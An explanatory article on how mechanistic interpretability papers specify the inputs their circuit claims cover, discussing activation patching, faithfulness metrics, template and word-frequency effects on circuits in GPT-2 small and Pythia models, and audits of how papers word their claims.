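# How to state which inputs an interpretability claim covers

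## What is the input domain of an interpretability claim?

Mechanistic interpretability studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Much of this work is on language models, which read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. To get from the text to the scores, it computes many layers of intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers try to find out which parts of the network matter for a given output and what each part contributes.

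Interpretability researchers run a model on a set of sentences and on others chosen for comparison, take measurements, and then draw a conclusion about how the model works. The input domain of that conclusion is the set of inputs for which it is supposed to hold, which may be much wider than the set they tested. The choice of inputs, comparisons and measurements can determine whether two findings conflict. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right, and that their results could not be compared because their experiments differed.

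### Claims, circuits and features

A mechanistic claim is a statement that named internal parts of a model carry out a named computation. An example is "These heads perform indirect object identification in GPT-2 small", which summarizes the main result of *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). GPT-2 small is an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. An attention head moves information from one token position to another. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* traces this prediction to 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

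Those heads and their connections form a circuit, which is a subset of a model's components and connections that, according to the claim, produces a given behaviour. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, define this precisely by representing the model as a graph. The nodes are the attention heads and the MLPs (the other main processing blocks in each layer), and an edge runs from each node to every later node that receives its output. A circuit is a subgraph that connects the input to the logits. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and Hanna and colleagues look for circuits with 1 to 2% of them.

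Heads and neurons are awkward units of analysis because a single one often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers typically label it by looking at the texts on which it is active. Claims about features have input domains too. A feature labeled with a concept may be inactive on some instances of that concept, a failure that Lan and colleagues list as absorption, so a label that fits the texts someone inspected may not hold for every instance of the concept.

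### Activation patching

Activation patching is the main experimental tool behind circuit claims. It replaces a component's activation with its value on another input and measures the change in output. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes it as three runs of the model.

1. In the clean run the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter stores the activations.
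2. In the comparison run, which the literature usually calls the corrupted run, it reads "The Colosseum is in", and the experimenter records the output.
3. In the patched run it reads "The Colosseum is in" again, but the experimenter overwrites one component's activation with the stored value from the clean run.

If the probability of "Paris" rises in the third run, the patched component carries information about which landmark the sentence names.

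Activations from the comparison input can also be patched into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the two directions test different things. Patching clean values into the comparison run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching comparison values into the clean run tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Suppose a component C fires only when A and B both do. Restoring either A or B alone changes nothing, because the other still has the wrong value, but disrupting either one breaks the behaviour. An experimenter who patched only clean values into the comparison run would find C and miss A and B.

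Either way, the result is about the difference between the two prompts. Both sentences above are in English and ask for a location, so the parts of the model that handle those facts receive the same values in both runs, and patching doesn't reveal them. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude more generally that patching is always based on prompt distributions and doesn't support claims about behaviour outside them.

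### Faithfulness

Once patching has turned up a candidate circuit, the usual check is to replace everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour survives. Faithfulness is the share that does. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, build the formula in two steps. Let M be a metric that scores the output. The behaviour Q is the change in that metric between the two inputs:

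Q = M(clean input) − M(comparison input)

faithfulness = Q(circuit) / Q(model)

Their running example is subject–verb agreement. The clean input is "The book on the table", the comparison input is "The books on the table", and the metric is the probability of singular verbs minus the probability of plural ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, the full model scores 0.50 on the clean input and −0.30 on the comparison input, so Q(model) is 0.50 − (−0.30) = 0.80. We then freeze everything outside the circuit at its activations from "The books on the table" and run the clean input, and the metric is 0.34. On the comparison input the circuit scores −0.30, like the full model, because the frozen parts hold the values they would have had anyway. So Q(circuit) is 0.34 − (−0.30) = 0.64, and faithfulness is 0.64 / 0.80 = 0.80.

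This number can fall below 0 or above 1, so "share" is a slightly loose term for it. A circuit can score above 1 if it omits parts that push against the right answer. For circuits made of features, *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports values as far apart as 0.07 and 3.48.

The formula can't be computed without a particular model to run, a clean sentence for the first term, and a comparison sentence. The comparison sentence is used twice, in the subtraction and as the source of the frozen activations, so changing it changes both the circuit's output and the value that output is measured against. A claim about agreement in general, rather than about the single example of a book on a table, also needs a rule for drawing many such pairs: a prompt distribution for the clean inputs and a reference distribution for the inputs they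 are compared with.

Even then, someone has to decide how to average. Suppose the model's Q is 1.0 and the circuit's is 0.9 on one pair, and they are 0.1 and 0.3 on another. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 0.60 / 0.55, or about 1.09. Averaging the ratios for each pair gives (0.9 + 3.0) / 2 = 1.95. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found the same effect on the real indirect-object circuit, where averaging the ratios produced substantially higher scores.

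Wang and colleagues used yet another version. Their metric was the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 for the full model and 0.46 less for the circuit, which is where the often-repeated figure of 87% comes from. They subtracted no comparison term, so their 87% is not the same quantity as a score of 0.87 from the Q formula.

### The claim written out

A fully explicit circuit claim would read roughly as follows: circuit C in model M reproduces behaviour B to within a tolerance τ, as measured by a given metric, on prompts from D, when a given intervention replaces everything outside C with values from reference R. The claim has seven things to specify besides the circuit itself. The example sentence about GPT-2 small gives two of them, and it names the second without defining it.

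| Argument | In the sentence | In the study by Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 small |
| Behaviour | "indirect object identification" | preferring the indirect object to the repeated subject as next token |
| Metric | absent | average logit difference between the two names |
| Prompts | absent | sentences from 15 templates |
| Reference | absent | the same templates with three unrelated names |
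| Intervention | absent | heads outside the circuit set to their average activation over the reference |
| Tolerance | absent | no threshold; a measured shortfall of 13% |

Filling in the right-hand column changes what the sentence means. The heads in "these heads perform" suffice only with the MLPs in place. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running throughout, and when they knocked out all MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. "Indirect object identification" covers only how the model chooses between names once it is going to output one, because setting a head to its average over the reference erases what varies there, such as which name the head carries, and preserves what is constant, such as the fact that a name comes next. Miller and colleagues point out that to also find the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, one should replace activations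 with zeros instead.

Miller and colleagues divide an intervention into six choices, including whether to replace whole components or single connections, which values to insert, and at which token positions. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all six choices the same way. From experiments on toy models whose algorithm they knew in advance, they conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until someone also specifies the intervention and the metric.

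### Tested domain and claimed domain

A claim's tested domain is the set of inputs on which researchers gathered the evidence, and its claimed domain is the set of inputs its wording covers. For the example sentence, the tested domain is a family of template sentences, while the claimed domain, on any ordinary reading, is every sentence in which GPT-2 small has to identify who receives something.

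Wang and colleagues give an example that falls between the two. John and Mary go to the store, an added sentence says "Mary had a good day", and John then gives a bottle of milk to someone the model must name. The task is still indirect object identification, but both names now occur twice, and the circuit relies on detecting the duplicated name. The model preferred the wrong name on 23% of such prompts, compared with 0.7% of the original ones. The heads that normally respond to the repeated "John" also attended to the second "Mary", and Wang and colleagues left what happens there outside their analysis. These errors don't refute the circuit, since it was the basis for predicting that duplicates would confuse the model, but they do show that the claim that it explains indirect object identification is too broad.

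Filters narrow the tested domain further, often for good reasons. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters in words, keeps only prompt pairs whose clean score is positive and exceeds the comparison score by more than 0.5. Hanna and colleagues dropped the prompts on which GPT-2 small barely managed to name a word's category ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems"), which left 198 prompts. If a model fails a task, there is no successful mechanism to find, and a Q near zero is a poor denominator. But the finding then covers only inputs on which the model already does well by a set margin, while a claim about "how the model counts letters" covers more. Whether evidence from these inputs supports the broader claim is a matter of statistical inference.

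### On average, on most inputs, on every input

Even when the domain D is settled, "the circuit does X on D" can mean three things. Let d(x) be the gap between the circuit's output and the model's output on input x.

- On average: the mean of d(x) over D is at most τ.
- On most of D: d(x) is at most τ for some stated share of inputs, say 95%.
- On every input: d(x) is at most τ for each x in D.

Most readers would probably take the sentence in the third sense, but the usual evidence is a mean score, which bears on the first. A mean gap of 0.1 is compatible with a perfect match on 99 of 100 inputs and a gap of 10 on the other. Because gaps cannot be negative, at most a tenth of the inputs can have a gap of ten times the mean or more. This limit does not apply when researchers compare average scores, as in the 87% figure, because a circuit that scores too high on some prompts and too low on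 others can then look nearly perfect.

This issue arises with the indirect-object circuit. Miller and colleagues found that it matches the model on average but misses on many single prompts, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Wu and colleagues reply that such extremes are largely benign, because they occur where the model's own Q is small and dividing by it inflates the score (the second invented pair above, 0.3 over 0.1, is a mild case). That seems right about the most extreme outliers, but the problem remains, because uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, found large misses with a measure that doesn't divide by Q.

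They used the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more, and computed it for a million combinations of clean and comparison inputs per circuit. For the indirect-object circuit, the mean was 5.15, the 99th percentile 9.25 and the maximum 14.64. Many of the worst cases involved romantic objects, such as a necklace or a kiss. A circuit for completing year ranges ("The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17") had lower divergence, with a mean of 2.09 and a maximum of 5.31, and its top answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases. The test was harsher than the original one, since the comparison sentence could differ in its object and place as well as its names. But under the changed metric and reference, the mean of 5.15 counts against the indirect-object claim on the first reading too.

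A claim under the third reading can be verified when the domain is small enough to check every input. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) analyzes a hand-built network that takes four shapes, each of three kinds, and judges whether two pairs match in the same way. The network has only 81 possible inputs, so a program can check them all, along with every swap of activations between them that the hypothesis covers. For larger problems, the paper defines an accuracy score explicitly as an average over a probability distribution of such swaps, which fits the first reading.

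Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, establish the third reading by proof. Their definition specifies a network, a region of inputs, the fixed values that replace everything outside the circuit, and a tolerance δ. It requires the circuit's output to stay within δ of the network's at every point in the region, and neural network verification software then certifies that this condition holds. On the image classifiers they tried, circuits found by ordinary sampling methods could stop being faithful after tiny changes to the input. The region consists of small neighbourhoods around chosen images, so "every input" in such a proof means every input close to those images. Text has no obvious equivalent of a slightly altered pixel, because a sentence changes by whole words.

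## What do published papers report about the inputs they studied?

### The prompts behind the indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues print all 15 of their templates in an appendix. One is "After [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]", where B is the giver and the model has to supply the final A. Each template comes in two name orders. Wang and colleagues call the order shown here BABA, and swapping the first two names gives ABBA. The names come from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. Every word on the lists is a single token, so that the sentences line up when activations are averaged at each position.

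If there are 20 places and 20 objects, the lists allow roughly 100 million different prompts, all built from the same 30 sentence frames. Wang and colleagues measured the model's performance on 100,000 prompts and averaged over more than 200 prompt pairs when they traced connections between heads. These samples are large enough to cover variation in names and objects, but we can't tell from them whether a different sentence frame would lead to a different circuit.

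The main text's definition of the task doesn't quite match the list of templates in the appendix. By the definition, a prompt has a dependent clause ("When Mary and John went to the store") followed by a main clause, and in all the examples the subject gives something to the indirect object. Only five of the 15 templates open with a dependent clause, and nine of the other ten consist of two separate sentences. In two templates, two people have a long argument and then one says something to the other, but nobody gives anything. A researcher who rebuilt the prompts from the definition would therefore get a different set from one who used the appendix.

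Wang and colleagues averaged activations over comparison prompts with three unrelated names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to". They call this distribution ABC. The original prompts each contain a repeated name, so averaging over them would have given the circuit that information without its having to compute it. They averaged within each template separately because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

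On the original prompts, GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but the right name's average probability is only 49%. The 87% figure for the circuit reflects only the comparison between the two names.

Some of the supporting evidence comes from other inputs. Wang and colleagues ran the model on sequences of 100 random tokens, each repeated once, and found that the heads they had labeled as detecting repetition also detected it in these sequences. In another test, they took the activations of four heads from prompts with a longer opening, and the logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57. A claim about a single head can therefore be tested on a wider range of inputs than the claim about the whole circuit in the same paper.

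### How the claim is worded

Wang and colleagues name the model and the task in their title and add the phrase "in the wild". In the abstract, they call indirect object identification a natural language task and describe their work as reverse-engineering a natural behavior. The model is natural in the sense that nobody trained it for the experiment. The sentences are less natural because a program generated them from templates, which the abstract doesn't mention. Their abstract on the conference website is slightly different, with 28 heads instead of 26 and a task that "requires logical reasoning".

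In its closing discussion, "Interpretability in the Wild" claims that a circuit in GPT-2 small "identifies indirect objects". It lists two main limitations: several of the components aren't understood, and the model is orders of magnitude smaller than the state of the art. It doesn't list the restriction to 15 templates. It predicts that some of its findings will recur elsewhere, and compares the study to work on model organisms in biology. A preliminary look at the next larger model, GPT-2 medium, gave a mixed result. A small set of heads again influenced the output directly, but not all of them attended to the two names.

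The papers include enough detail for a careful reader to reconstruct the tested domain almost completely, but that detail is in an appendix. Someone who reads only the title and abstract will think the claim is about a task in general.

### A single template for "greater than"

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied the year-range task, whose circuit held up better in the adversarial testing described earlier. They used one template, "The <noun> lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX", which the model should complete with a two-digit number greater than YY. The noun comes from a pool of 120 words for things that have a duration, such as "war" or "pilgrimage", all listed in an appendix.

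Hanna, Liu and Variengien give a reason for each restriction on the years. GPT-2's tokenizer encodes frequent years, such as multiples of 100, as single tokens and splits less frequent ones into two. The model could in principle predict "00" after "17", but "1700" is never split in ordinary text, so the experiment would test for a sequence of tokens that was absent from the model's training. They therefore left out all single-token years. They also left out the highest and lowest remaining year of each century as start years, so that every prompt has at least one right and one wrong answer.

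Even so, the paper describes the years in two ways that can't both be right. The task definition limits the century to 11 through 17 and the last two digits to 02 through 98, which allows at most 7 × 97 = 679 start years. The description of the performance test gives a pool of 768 years between 1000 and 1899. The discrepancy probably doesn't affect the finding, but it leaves unclear whether the tested domain includes the 1800s, since the first description excludes them and the second includes them.

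The comparison input is the same sentence with a start year that ends in 01. Hanna, Liu and Variengien scored the model by the total probability of the later years minus that of the others. On 10,000 prompts, the full model scored 81.7% and the circuit scored 72.7%. They used a smaller set of 490 prompts to find the circuit's components, for computational reasons.

They word their claim more broadly than the template in two ways. The title refers to "GPT-2", a family of models in four sizes, though a footnote narrows this to GPT-2 small. They also conclude in the abstract that the mechanism "activates across diverse contexts", and they support this later in the paper by examining other tasks that require a greater-than comparison and activate the same circuit. They limit the claim by saying that the mechanism does more than memorize but doesn't amount to full mathematical competence.

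### A benchmark with fixed inputs

Benchmark builders have to fix the inputs in advance so that the methods they compare solve the same problem. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) provide a fixed comparison input for every prompt in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate circuits and variables inside language models. They argue that the comparison input largely defines the task. For instance, if the comparison input replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name rather than producing the right name.

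Their four tasks vary a good deal in how much language they cover:

- 40,000 generated sentences for indirect object identification;
- about 75,000 addition and subtraction problems, with six wordings for each pair of numbers;
- 260 multiple-choice questions, all about the color of an object;
- 7,500 grade-school science questions from an existing test, in an easy and a hard part.

The indirect object identification task also has a private test set, with names and objects that don't occur in the public data. It tests whether a result carries over to new words, but not whether it carries over to new sentence frames.

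Mueller and colleagues also report each model's accuracy on each task, which shows where there is a successful mechanism to look for. GPT-2 small gets 92% of the indirect-object prompts right but only 6% of the color questions, where guessing randomly among the four letters would give 25%.

The 92% figure is one of at least three for the same model on a task of the same name. Wang and colleagues report 99.3%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a study of sparse features in GPT-2 small, reports 79.7% and places this within an expected range of roughly 80%. Part of the spread probably comes from scoring. Wang and colleagues count a prompt as a success whenever the right name scores higher than the wrong one, even if the model's top prediction is "the", while Mueller and colleagues let the model generate its answer. The prompts differ too, so a reader needs both the prompt set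 and the scoring rule to tell whether the three numbers conflict.

The choice of measure also affects what a study can find. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* uses the task partly because the model gets some prompts right and others wrong. With Wang and colleagues' measure, the study would have had few failures to examine.

### The descriptions side by side

The table is an informal reading of the three data descriptions, without a coding scheme or a second coder. The entries on length are inferred from the printed examples.

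| | Wang and colleagues | Hanna, Liu and Variengien | Mueller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | generated; 100,000 for the model's baseline | generated; 10,000 for the main evaluation, 490 for the search | 40,000 indirect-object sentences, plus three other tasks |
| Templates | 15, each in two name orders | 1 | six wordings per arithmetic problem; a four-option format for the questions |
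| Restrictions | single-token names, places and objects | two-token years, minus the highest and lowest of each century | names that are a single token in every tested model |
| Model | GPT-2 small, with a brief look at GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 small, by a footnote | Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, GPT-2 small |
| Length | one or two short sentences | one unfinished sentence | from one sentence to a question with four options |
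| Reference | same template, three unrelated names, averaged per template | same sentence, start year ending in 01 | one or more fixed comparison inputs per prompt |

Most of the details are available in some form for these papers, which are among the better-known ones and may well be more careful than average. The papers differ in where the details appear and whether the claim refers to them. The restrictions come largely from the tokenizer and the need to align positions, so they exclude inputs for technical reasons that have little to do with the task. For example, indirect object identification covers long and rare names as well as "Mary", but the template sentences used to test the 26 heads didn't include long or rare ones.

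### An audit of unstated assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, read and coded many papers to find out how common a related omission is, the failure to state identification assumptions. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for an experimental result to support a causal claim. For example, if patching a head changes the output, we can credit the head's usual pathway only if the patch didn't also activate a parallel pathway that is normally inactive.

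One coder went through ten papers from four areas of interpretability, including Wang and colleagues' study and two Anthropic papers on sparse autoencoders. Two coders then independently classified 30 papers based on their titles, abstracts and metadata. The last column of the table gives Cohen's kappa for these two coders, which is 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

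| Question | Ten papers, one coder | Raw agreement on the 30 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim? | 2 explicitly, 8 implicitly; none names its basis | 80% | 0.56 |
| Does the paper state its identification assumptions? | none in a dedicated section; 6 partly, 4 not at all | 57% | 0.26 |
| Is there a test that could falsify the claim? | none; 3 have a partial sensitivity analysis | 77% | 0.52 |
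| Does a score such as faithfulness stand in for the assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no | 77% | 0.43 |

The coders found no dedicated section on identification assumptions in any of the 30 papers. They found a score used in place of the assumptions in 19 or 26 papers, depending on how one settles the coders' disagreements.

The zero out of 30 is weak evidence because abstracts don't normally list a paper's sections, so coders who read only abstracts would have found few such sections even if they were common. The zero out of ten is stronger evidence because that coder searched the main texts, but Lin and Liu picked those papers by hand and say the sample can't establish how widespread the pattern is.

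Individual codes in the audit may also be unreliable. Lin and Liu write that Wang and colleagues patched 10 heads and never engaged with the possibility of parallel pathways. But the circuit has 26 heads, including eight backups that Wang and colleagues discovered when they knocked out the main name-copying heads and the logit difference dropped by only 5%. They then devised a test for missing pathways, which knocks out the same heads in the circuit and in the full model and checks whether both degrade alike. A targeted search found sets of heads for which the two differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Wang and colleagues report that the circuit failed this test, yet the audit lists their paper as having no falsifiability test.

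Lin and Liu propose a disclosure norm with five requirements:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
2. If the claim is causal, name the strategy that identifies the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, a sensitivity analysis or a description of what would count against it.
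5. Discuss how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail.

For the indirect-object circuit, the numbered list would contain three assumptions: the circuit includes all the pathways for the task, patching does not activate parallel pathways, and the logit difference captures the behavior. Lin and Liu anticipate the objection that such sections could become boilerplate, and answer that reviewers should be told to distinguish substantive assumptions from perfunctory ones.

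An author could meet all five requirements without mentioning a template. The format allows an assumption about inputs, for instance that the heads found on 15 templates also perform the task in other sentences, but none of Lin and Liu's examples includes one. Their audit also didn't code for prompts, filters or comparison inputs.

### A pilot study of claim wording

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) examined wording more directly in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They sort both methods and claims into three levels. At the first level, a researcher only observes, for example by training a classifier to read a concept off the activations. At the second, the researcher intervenes, as in activation patching. The third covers claims about what would have happened in a particular case and about unique or necessary mechanisms. Their gap score is the claim's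 level minus the method's, or zero if the method's level is at least as high.

Their coding guide includes the sentence "These heads perform the IOI (indirect object identification) task", which is almost the example sentence from the start of this discussion. They put the verb "perform" at level three and patching at level two, so the sentence has a gap of one.

A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, extracted and scored 186 claims from 50 papers under human oversight. Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 53.5% had a gap (95% confidence interval roughly 44% to 63%). The gap was one level for 76 claims and two levels for 23. Circuit-discovery papers had the highest average rate, at 64%. Claims in abstracts had a gap about as often as claims elsewhere (53.3% against 52.9%), so a shortage of space doesn't seem to be the cause.

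The 53.5% figure depends on which model scores the claims and how. When Joshi and colleagues had seven language models rescore the same claims, the share with a gap ranged from 34% to 66%. Claude Opus 4.5 itself found 42% when it worked from a fixed prompt. Agreement on the level of a claim's wording was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the threshold of 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance. The rate falls to 47% if claims are not counted as having a gap when their only fault is a conventional phrase, such as "the circuit" for the circuit that a study happened to find.

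The classification isn't entirely consistent within the paper either. The coding guide treats "encodes" as a level-three claim, but a checklist for authors in the same appendix gives "X encodes Y" as an example of level one. Joshi and colleagues ask readers not to cite the rate as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy, and it would be poor evidence for that. It does support the more modest conclusion that common verbs in this field can be read as claiming more than the experiments justify.

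The gap score measures the strength of a causal claim, and a claim can have the right strength but still cover too many inputs. Another example sentence in the coding guide, "Ablating these heads degrades performance", counts as a good match for an ablation experiment, though it doesn't specify the prompts on which performance degrades. So neither this pilot nor Lin and Liu's audit shows how often papers report their input domain.

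### What a conference checklist asks

Lin and Liu want NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, three large machine-learning conferences, to add their norm to the checklists that authors fill in on submission. The NeurIPS checklist already covers scope. In the first item of the 2024 version, authors state whether the main claims in the abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope. Under the guidelines for that item, claims should reflect how far the results can be expected to generalize. In the item on limitations, authors are told to consider the scope of their claims, for example if they tested an approach on only a few datasets.

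Authors answer each item with yes, no or "not applicable" and justify the answer in a sentence or two. An invented answer for a circuit paper might be "Yes. The abstract describes the circuit and our evaluation of it." That answer would be equally true whether the study used one template or a thousand. Neither item includes a specific question about the templates, the filter or the comparison inputs.

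## How should the prompts and templates be described?

A checklist question about templates is worth answering only if templates affect the findings. Several groups have tested this by changing the prompts while keeping the task fixed, then checking whether the circuit changes.

Most of them use automated methods, which estimate how much each edge affects the output and keep the edges that matter most. To compare two circuits, they usually compute the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 54, the index is 54 / 146 = 0.37, so circuits can share more than half their edges and still have an index below 0.4.

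### Changing the sentence frame

Wu and colleagues distinguish two ways prompts can change a circuit: resampling variance, which comes from drawing a fresh batch of prompts from the same distribution, and rephrasing variance, which comes from wording the same task differently. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, had already tested for both in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using EAP-IG, a common scoring method. They resampled each dataset 100 times with replacement and reran the whole procedure each time. They also paraphrased the prompts, except those for subject–verb agreement, which they considered too simple. They concluded that small changes in the data can produce vastly different circuits.

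Some of the resampling variance comes from the scoring method. Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. With CEAP, a scoring method they developed, the circuits overlapped at least as much as with EAP-IG.

Even with better scoring, circuits still varied when prompts were rephrased. Wu and colleagues extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, spread over different templates. The tasks were subject–verb agreement, indirect object identification and greater-than, and the models were GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. They made the circuits just large enough for faithfulness to be within 0.2 of a perfect score on average. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits shared many edges within a group and almost none across groups. Wu and colleagues report that circuits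 depended on the template for all three tasks in both models.

The list of agreement templates suggests a possible reason. After "The book from the shelves", the verb has to agree with "book", so the model must carry information forward past another noun. After "The books that the author", the next verb has to agree with "author", the last word of the prompt. The clean and comparison prompts differ in an earlier noun in nine of the 15 sentence frames, and in the final noun in the other six. Attention heads move information between positions, so we expect them to matter more in the nine frames where the earlier noun differs. Sorting the circuits by the position of the differing noun would test this conjecture.

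*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) reports template effects found with a method that needs no comparison prompt. The method starts from the components that directly affect the answer and identifies, for each attention head involved, which earlier components made it attend where it did. Repeating this step backwards gives a circuit for a single prompt. Each edge in the circuit carries a signal, which is a direction in the activations that one component writes and a later head responds to.

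Franco and colleagues traced circuits for indirect-object prompts with 15 wordings, each in both name orders (ABBA and BABA). In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into one cluster for each name order, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed a larger number of small clusters that followed the wording. A study of GPT-2 small that used many wordings but only one name order could therefore miss the distinction that matters most in that model. In mGPT, a multilingual model, the circuits for prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese grouped first by name order and then by language.

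In GPT-2 small, the two clusters use head (9,9) differently. This head copies the right name to the output, but it receives very different signals in the two name orders. In the BABA prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. In ABBA prompts the right name comes first, so this cue doesn't help, and the head relies on more general signs of repeated structure. Franco and colleagues call these descriptions of the signals suggestive but not conclusive, because a language model wrote them and an automated judge checked them. The comparison also uses one representative circuit per cluster.

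### Changing how common the words are

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the prompt layout fixed and changed only the words. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target. The words came from four frequency bands, based on how often each word occurs in The Pile, the Pythia models' training corpus. Each band had 703 lowercase words, matched across bands for length. A fifth condition drew from all four bands, with common words more likely, as in ordinary text. Five conditions, five Pythia models and three fresh draws per condition gave 75 circuits.

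Circuits from different bands differed only slightly more than circuits from repeated draws within the same band. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the mean Jaccard index was 0.366 between bands and 0.385 within them. The gap was statistically reliable in all five models but never exceeded 0.032.

Makou and colleagues then ran each circuit on prompts from the other bands. The circuits from the largest model averaged 88% accuracy on the band they came from and 86% on the others. They also built a shared core from the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions. In every model above 70 million parameters, this core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance, and the circuits themselves kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. The 99% figure depends on the "three of five" rule, since the edges found in all five conditions recovered only 14% of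 the circuits' performance in the largest model.

A further test replaced the model's internal state at the last position with its state on a prompt from another band. In the four larger models, the output matched the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. This suggests that the bands share one copying mechanism.

A test that finds no difference is informative only if it would have detected a real one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small models on a task with two known routes to an answer, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorized table. In the six models where separate ablations confirmed that the routes used different components, the mean Jaccard index was 0.79 between circuits for the same route and 0.21 between circuits for different routes. Accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 58% when a circuit ran on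 the other route's prompts, where guessing between the two routes' answers would give about 50%.

A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement produced another 75 circuits. These also transferred well between bands, though in one of the five models a circuit did 1.9 percentage points better on its own band. Makou and colleagues list several limits. They used one model family and two tasks and varied only word frequency. Their circuits don't distinguish token positions or features inside a component, so they would miss specialization at those levels. On the copying task, the transfer test could also miss an own-band advantage of less than about one to three percentage points.

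Word frequency still affected some results. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on common words, but circuits from the two common bands scored only 72% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits for rarer words being larger and containing most of the edges in the others. The prediction also settled later for rare words, 78 to 90% of the way through the layers, compared with 61 to 72% for common words. A claim about which components copy a word may hold for all four bands, but a claim about the layer at which the answer appears needs to include how common the words were.

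### Do these findings conflict?

Wu and colleagues conclude that different templates activate different circuits, while Makou and colleagues conclude that different circuits can implement one mechanism. Both could be right, because they changed different things. Even in their agreement experiments, Wu and colleagues used 15 sentence frames, while Makou and colleagues varied noun frequency in prompts that all had one distracting noun between subject and verb. A model might handle rare and common words in the same way but handle two sentence structures differently.

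Wu and colleagues also found substantial overlap between circuits within each group of templates and almost none between the groups. If the template effect were only extraction noise, circuits for the same template should differ about as much as circuits for different templates, which is roughly what happened with the frequency bands. The template results look more like those from the two-route models, but they don't prove that the model uses different mechanisms for different templates. If it has redundant pathways, the method might consistently select one on some templates and another on the rest.

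Researchers could test whether a circuit transfers between templates by extracting it from template A and running it on template B. Makou and colleagues point out that Franco and colleagues didn't test this. Wu and colleagues mention one relevant case, in which they tried to push the model towards plural verbs on one prompt using a circuit from another, but the model shifted towards singular verbs instead. This is a reason to doubt that such interventions carry over, but one case doesn't show how often they fail or whether the template is responsible.

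*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) runs a transfer test on indirect object identification. It tests the circuit for the ordinary prompts on variants that mention the indirect object more often. In one variant, "Mary" occurs three times and "John" twice, so a circuit that suppresses the most repeated name should wrongly answer "John". Researchers could run the same kind of test on the two groups of agreement templates.

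They would need to run the test in both directions and include repeated draws from each template as a baseline. If the circuits work on each other's templates, their different edges are poor evidence that the mechanisms differ. A failure is harder to interpret, because the 72% score above came from circuits that probably share a mechanism with the circuits for rarer words but were too small to do as well. Repeating the test with larger circuits, or with both sets of edges combined, would help show whether a circuit failed because it lacked a part or because it uses a different mechanism.

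Franco and colleagues have some evidence beyond overlap because they also compare what the signals contain. If head (9,9) looks for the second item of a pair in only one of the two name orders, GPT-2 small finds the right name in two ways, though the same head delivers it. Whether that counts as one mechanism or two depends on how much detail the claim includes. "Head (9,9) copies the indirect object" can cover both name orders, but an explanation of how the head finds the name has to treat them separately.

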